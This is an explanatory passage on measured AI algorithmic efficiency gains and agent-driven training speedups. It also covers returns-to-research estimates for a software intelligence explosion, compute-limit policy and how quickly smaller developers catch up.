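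The gap is also larger than it looks, because a 52-fold speedup is equivalent to nearly 400 successive 1% cuts in time, while a 2% cut is equivalent to about two. But each of those two cuts may be harder to achieve than most of the 400.

| AI system and task | Starting point | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models on Anthropic's training-code task | Unoptimized code | about 52 |
| AlphaEvolve on Klarna's model | A company's own training code | 2 |
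| Autoresearch on nanochat | A few months of tuning, mainly by one person | 1.22 |
| Opus 4.7 on the optimizer track | The best public human record | 1.02, in steps |
| Opus 4.8 on the NanoGPT speedrun | 78 successive records | about 1.015 |
| AlphaEvolve on Gemini | Google's own training code | 1.01 |

The table covers different systems and tasks, so the starting point cannot be the only reason the speedups differ. For example, Gemini's speedup is low partly because AlphaEvolve changed one small part of the program.

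Anthropic's result is more useful for comparing one model with another. If every model started from the same code, the rise from 3 to 52 means the newer ones are much better at applying known ways to speed up a program. It provides little evidence of how much they could improve Anthropic's own training code, which skilled engineers have already tuned. Some of the rise could also come from training the newer models on similar tasks.

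### People working with agents, and newer models

METR's horizons apply only to agents working alone. A person who chooses the ideas and has an agent run the experiments might do better than either could separately, but METR has not measured this. It cites an Anthropic estimate that AI makes researchers about four times as productive, and a METR study that puts the figure at about two. Both estimates are self-reported, and Anthropic and METR both advise caution in interpreting them. Anthropic also says that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code with the help of its Mythos model, but more code does not necessarily mean faster research.

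The models METR tested are no longer the newest, and there seem to be no published expenditure horizons for later ones. Fulcrum's CIFAR-10 test suggests that later models may do better, since Claude Fable 5 took 8% off a record time that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had failed to improve.

Prime Intellect has since tested more models on the optimizer track, starting from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps. GPT-5.5 came 18th, reaching 3,234 steps in about a day. That closed 8% of the gap between the baseline and the lowest result anyone had claimed, 2,600 steps, which the contest had not yet accepted. If the claim holds, the number of steps has fallen by another 11% since Claude Code's record in May.

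## What the measured rates imply for the pace of capability progress

How much AI systems could speed up AI progress depends partly on how much of that progress comes from better methods rather than more computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If it grows fivefold a year and efficiency triples each year, close to Ho and colleagues' figure of 2.8, then effective compute, the product of the two, grows 15-fold a year.

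Because the factors multiply, their shares are easiest to compare as logarithms:

ln 3 / ln 15 = 1.10 / 2.71 ≈ 41%

Efficiency supplies about 41% of the growth in effective compute, and extra computation supplies the other 59%. If computation stopped growing, effective compute would grow at about 41% of its former pace. The pace could fall further, because methods that save more in larger runs would stop bringing new gains. If efficiency improved 1.6 times a year, Gundlach's rate for the NanoGPT speedrun, effective compute would grow at about 17% of its former pace (ln 1.6 / ln 15).

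| Efficiency gain per year | Share of growth from efficiency | Years to a 100-fold gain if computation grows 5-fold a year | Years to a 100-fold gain if computation is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 23% | 2.2 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 41% | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 59% | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The rate of 10-fold a year is Ho's guess for all of training. As long as computation keeps growing, the disagreement about efficiency changes the wait for a 100-fold gain by only a year. If computation stays fixed, the same gain would take between two and ten years, depending on which efficiency estimate is right.

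Computation can't grow fivefold a year for long. Even if a dollar buys 30% more of it each year, the cost of the largest run grows about 3.8-fold a year, so a cost of $100 million would reach $84 billion after five years. Cunningham and colleagues also list electricity and local opposition as possible limits. They cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local protests.

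### From effective compute to capability

Capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rises with the logarithm of training compute, so fifteen times the effective compute does not make a model fifteen times as capable. The ECI, which builds on the Rosetta Stone study, combines many benchmarks into one score. Cunningham and colleagues compared ECI scores with training compute across models and found that the score rises by about 6.5 points for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of compute. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 15 points, and a one-point gain takes about 17% more compute.

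On that basis, 15-fold annual growth should add 17.6 points a year. Anthropic's models seem to have improved more slowly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out at most 17 months earlier, in February 2025. At 17.6 points a year, 17 months would have added about 25 points.

Anthropic's effective compute may have grown less than 15-fold a year, or the slope of 6.5 may be too high, since some of the gains in a comparison across models can come from better methods rather than more computation. The slope also applies to efficiency only if doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling computation at every scale, which is not true of methods whose efficiency gains vary with scale.

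A single score also hides differences between skills. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164 in September 2026, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. No single figure for each model's effective compute could predict both results.

Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks without improving them as much at other work. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, since models apply some of what they learn to new tasks.

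### The returns parameter

The growth arithmetic uses constant rates, but the rates might rise if AI systems took over AI research. These systems could improve their own training and reduce the compute they need to run, so that the same chips could run more copies to look for further improvements. A software intelligence explosion would occur if this loop ran fast enough to cause an enormous rise in capability without more hardware.

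The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues argue that one might not follow, even if AI systems did all the research, because improvements may become harder to find.

Most analyses describe this difficulty with a returns parameter, *r*. Doubling all the research effort spent so far multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. If *r* is 1, efficiency doubles, and if *r* is 2, it quadruples.

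Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, and doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research those chips can do. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before, but the AI workforce is twice as productive. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r*)/2:

| *r* | Effort for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Months for the first four doublings |
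|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 6, 12, 24, 48 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 |

When *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though the researchers keep improving. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes growth above 1 as potentially hyperbolic. In the last row, the times never add up to more than about 20 months, so the formula predicts infinite efficiency within that period. Some physical limit would stop the process first, and *r* could also fall along the way.

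### Estimates of *r* and two corrections

If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the ratio of their growth rates:

*r* = ln(yearly growth in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in research effort)

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both grow by a factor of about 3 a year, which makes *r* equal to 1. Their figure for research effort is rough. They cite estimates that staff at leading developers grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year and the world's supply of AI chips by a factor of 3.3. But not all employees are researchers, and there is hardly any public data on how much developers spend on running AI systems for research.

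*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The ranges are wide and fall on both sides of 1. Ho and Whitfill conclude that an explosion is hard to rule out, but that the data on effort and results are very imperfect.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied the same question in a 2025 report for Forethought. According to Cunningham and colleagues, past progress in AI software gives no sign that it would accelerate if the number of human researchers stayed constant, so acceleration would require an additional feedback loop in which AI systems do research. Eth and Davidson pointed out that existing estimates of *r* rely on a threefold annual efficiency gain, which may be too low.

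With Ho's guess of 10 times a year, *r* would rise from 1 to about 2.1. Ho expects this correction to raise the estimates several-fold, but the formula uses logarithms, so they would only about double. Research effort has probably also grown faster recently, which would reduce the increase.

Scale-dependence lowers *r*, because the usual calculation credits research effort with gains that came only from larger runs. Forethought's doubling times for efficiency, about 7 months as computation grew and 13 at constant computation, leave 7/13, or 54%, of the logarithmic growth:

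| Measured efficiency gain per year | *r* from the full gain | *r* from the part that remains at constant computation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The two corrections roughly cancel, leaving *r* close to 1. But the 54% is for pretraining and depends mostly on the switch to the Transformer, so it may not apply to the post-training gains in Ho's 10. Forethought notes that without that switch, the doubling time at constant computation would be far longer than 13 months.

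After reviewing this evidence, Ho considered an explosion less likely, but he still gives roughly a 15% chance to an efficiency gain as extreme as 100,000-fold in one year.

### Whether research could proceed without more computation

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the possible bottleneck with a deliberately extreme formula, in which *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training computation:

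capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose *T* stays at 100. Raising *A* from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000, but improving the algorithms beyond that has no effect until *T* grows. A large team of AI researchers would reach this limit sooner but would not raise it.

They also give a reason to doubt that real research works this way. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected more computation each year and had little reason to look for other methods. If computation were fixed, researchers would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories do now.

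The NanoGPT speedrun is a small example of such a search, and its speedups slowed to just under twofold a year once contestants had used up most of the published ideas. AI researchers would have to find new ideas much faster than that to make up for fixed computation.

Ho thinks progress might also come from better data, such as better reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks that developers use in post-training), but he doesn't know how much. He thinks large gains at fixed computation are probably hard to find, since otherwise people would have found more of them already.

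Experiments take computation too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If a company had ten times as many researchers but no more chips, each would have a tenth as much computation for testing ideas. Better judgement about which ideas to test could partly make up for this, but attempts to measure how well researchers can substitute for experiments have been inconclusive.

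Small tests don't fully solve the problem. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that the need to divide work and combine results could also limit progress, even with millions of AI researchers.

### How scale-dependence could raise the odds

Forethought accepts that scale-dependence makes past progress at constant computation look slower, which counts against an explosion. But scale-dependence also makes the past a weaker guide to future progress. Each increase in computation may make new methods worthwhile, and researchers can't predict how many there will be or how much they will save.

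An explosion that began when developers could train on 10^32 FLOP might therefore draw on methods that are useless at 10^27. Forethought compares this to organising people. Organising 10,000 people well probably brings larger gains than organising ten well, and nobody could learn to do it by working only with groups of ten.

More computation can also make good methods easier to recognise. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer yet, even a badly built one would stand out today, because it might still be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one. At small scale, a poor version might have shown no advantage over a carefully tuned LSTM.

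This argument mainly widens the range of possible outcomes. It gives a reason to distrust low estimates of *r* but offers no measurement to support a high one. It also applies to explosions that begin after a large increase in computation, so it gives little reason to expect one on today's chips.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues follow the loop step by step. Better efficiency raises capability, greater capability makes research more productive, and more research raises efficiency again. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three effects is greater than 1:

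return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research, *r*, is assumed to be 1, and the last term is the slope of 6.5, so the condition holds if each ECI point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

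The estimate of the actual gain uses the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Studies from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI helped engineers, while Anthropic's engineers recently reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the product of the three effects is about 0.56.

With a product of 0.56, each round of feedback is a little over half as large as the last, so a 10% efficiency gain would eventually level off at a total gain of about 24%. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls a similar quantity a reproduction number, a term from epidemiology. It points out that this number could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, and that progress can also be rapid while it is below 1, for example because developers keep adding chips.

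The fourfold figure is probably too high, and technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The table shows how the strength of the loop changes with the productivity gain over those 16 points and the rate at which efficiency improves:

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Loop strength if efficiency improves 3-fold a year | Loop strength if efficiency improves 10-fold a year |
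|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination passes the threshold, and it relies on the doubtful fourfold figure. It also assumes that research effort still grows threefold a year. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. If total research effort is now growing faster than threefold, each unit of effort brings a smaller return than the table assumes.

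The 9% is an average over all 16 points, and AI probably helped research much less over the earlier points than over the later ones. If the whole fourfold gain came over the last nine points, the return over those nine would be about 15%, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak to sustain acceleration now, but that it is getting stronger. In a METR note (2026) about an earlier version of the paper, two of them call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

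A higher productivity figure for engineers would not be enough to determine how fast capabilities will progress, because engineers' work is only one input to research. In METR's tests on the speedrun, agents stopped finding useful improvements after a few thousand dollars of spending, which suggests that the gains from running more AI researchers can shrink quickly.

An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training requires two processes that each account for half of the computation, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's computation by a factor of 100 reduces the total from 100 units to 50.5, so efficiency almost doubles. Progress would seem very fast for a while and then stall until someone improved the other process.

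Even a lasting acceleration might be limited to certain skills. AI systems can test changes to code or training methods quickly, so they may get much better at this work without improving as much at tasks where success is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a general one.

Greater capability can also bring in revenue that pays for more chips, which can raise capability further. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calibration, partly because they expect it to work more slowly. It would raise capability even if *r* were well below 1, but only as long as developers could buy and power the chips.

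Forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. In an August 2025 survey by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, so that three years' growth would take one year. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, gave an 8% chance. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system could exist without accelerating progress if *r* were low or computation were scarce.

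### Limits on training runs

The rate of efficiency progress also determines how long a legal limit on computation would restrict capability. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The proposal assumes that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

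After five years at that rate, a run at the limit would have the same effect as a much larger run using the original methods:

10^24 × 3^5 ≈ 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP

At 1.6 times a year, the equivalent is only about 10^25. The table also gives the limit that regulators would need after five years to keep the highest permitted capability unchanged:

| Efficiency gain per year | Effect of a 10^24 FLOP run after five years | Limit needed to keep capability unchanged |
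|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 |
| 10 | 10^29 | 10^19 |

At 10 times a year, the limit would soon be close to the size of the speedrun's first run, and regulators could hardly enforce a limit that small. The proposal therefore also calls for restricting research into better algorithms, though it describes such restrictions as normally a bad idea.

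Forethought argues that scale-dependence weakens the case for restricting research. If much of the past gain came from larger runs, progress under a fixed limit on the size of training runs should be slower than threefold a year, and the limit would hold capability down for longer. But a limit would give developers a strong reason to look for methods that suit runs just below it, and nobody has measured how fast they would find them.

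A limit set in FLOP could also allow, from the start, more capable models than intended. If Magic's claim about its run of 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP is true, and the method works for skills other than predicting text, a developer could already match DeepSeek V4 Pro with a sixth of the permitted computation.

Scale-dependence works against the opposite policy, in which developers keep enlarging their training runs but slow research on algorithms. A plan called *AI 2040* would let the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts this would work, because such large runs would make new methods more valuable and easier to notice.

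### How capabilities reach smaller developers

Efficiency gains let smaller developers reproduce what larger ones have already done. Suppose a leading developer needs 10^26 FLOP to reach some capability, and a smaller one can use only 10^24. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the smaller developer waits 4.2 years. At 16 times a year, the median in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, it waits about 20 months. The wait is shorter if the smaller developer's computation also grows.

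The leader also keeps improving. If the smaller developer has a hundredth of the leader's effective compute, both use the same methods, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year for each, the smaller one reaches every capability about 1.7 years after the leader, because effective compute takes that long to grow 100-fold.

In practice, two developers may not have the same methods. Muon spread quickly because its inventors published it, but large companies keep many of their methods secret. Methods whose gains grow with scale also favour the developer with more computation. Suppose one developer trains a Transformer with 100 times as much computation as another. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula for the Transformer's gain over the LSTM, an LSTM would need about 600 times as much computation to match the larger run as to match the smaller one.

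Distillation from leading models also helps smaller developers catch up. Ho thinks it may partly explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months while using less training computation.

Catch-up rates matter most for dangerous capabilities. Ho gives the example of a model good enough to help novices develop biological weapons. At first, only a few large companies could train it, and they could restrict who uses it. If efficiency improves quickly and the methods spread, novices could soon afford to train such a model themselves. In the example of a 100-fold difference in computation, governments would have between 20 months and about four years to prepare, depending on which rate is right. They would have less time if the original developer released the model for anyone to download.
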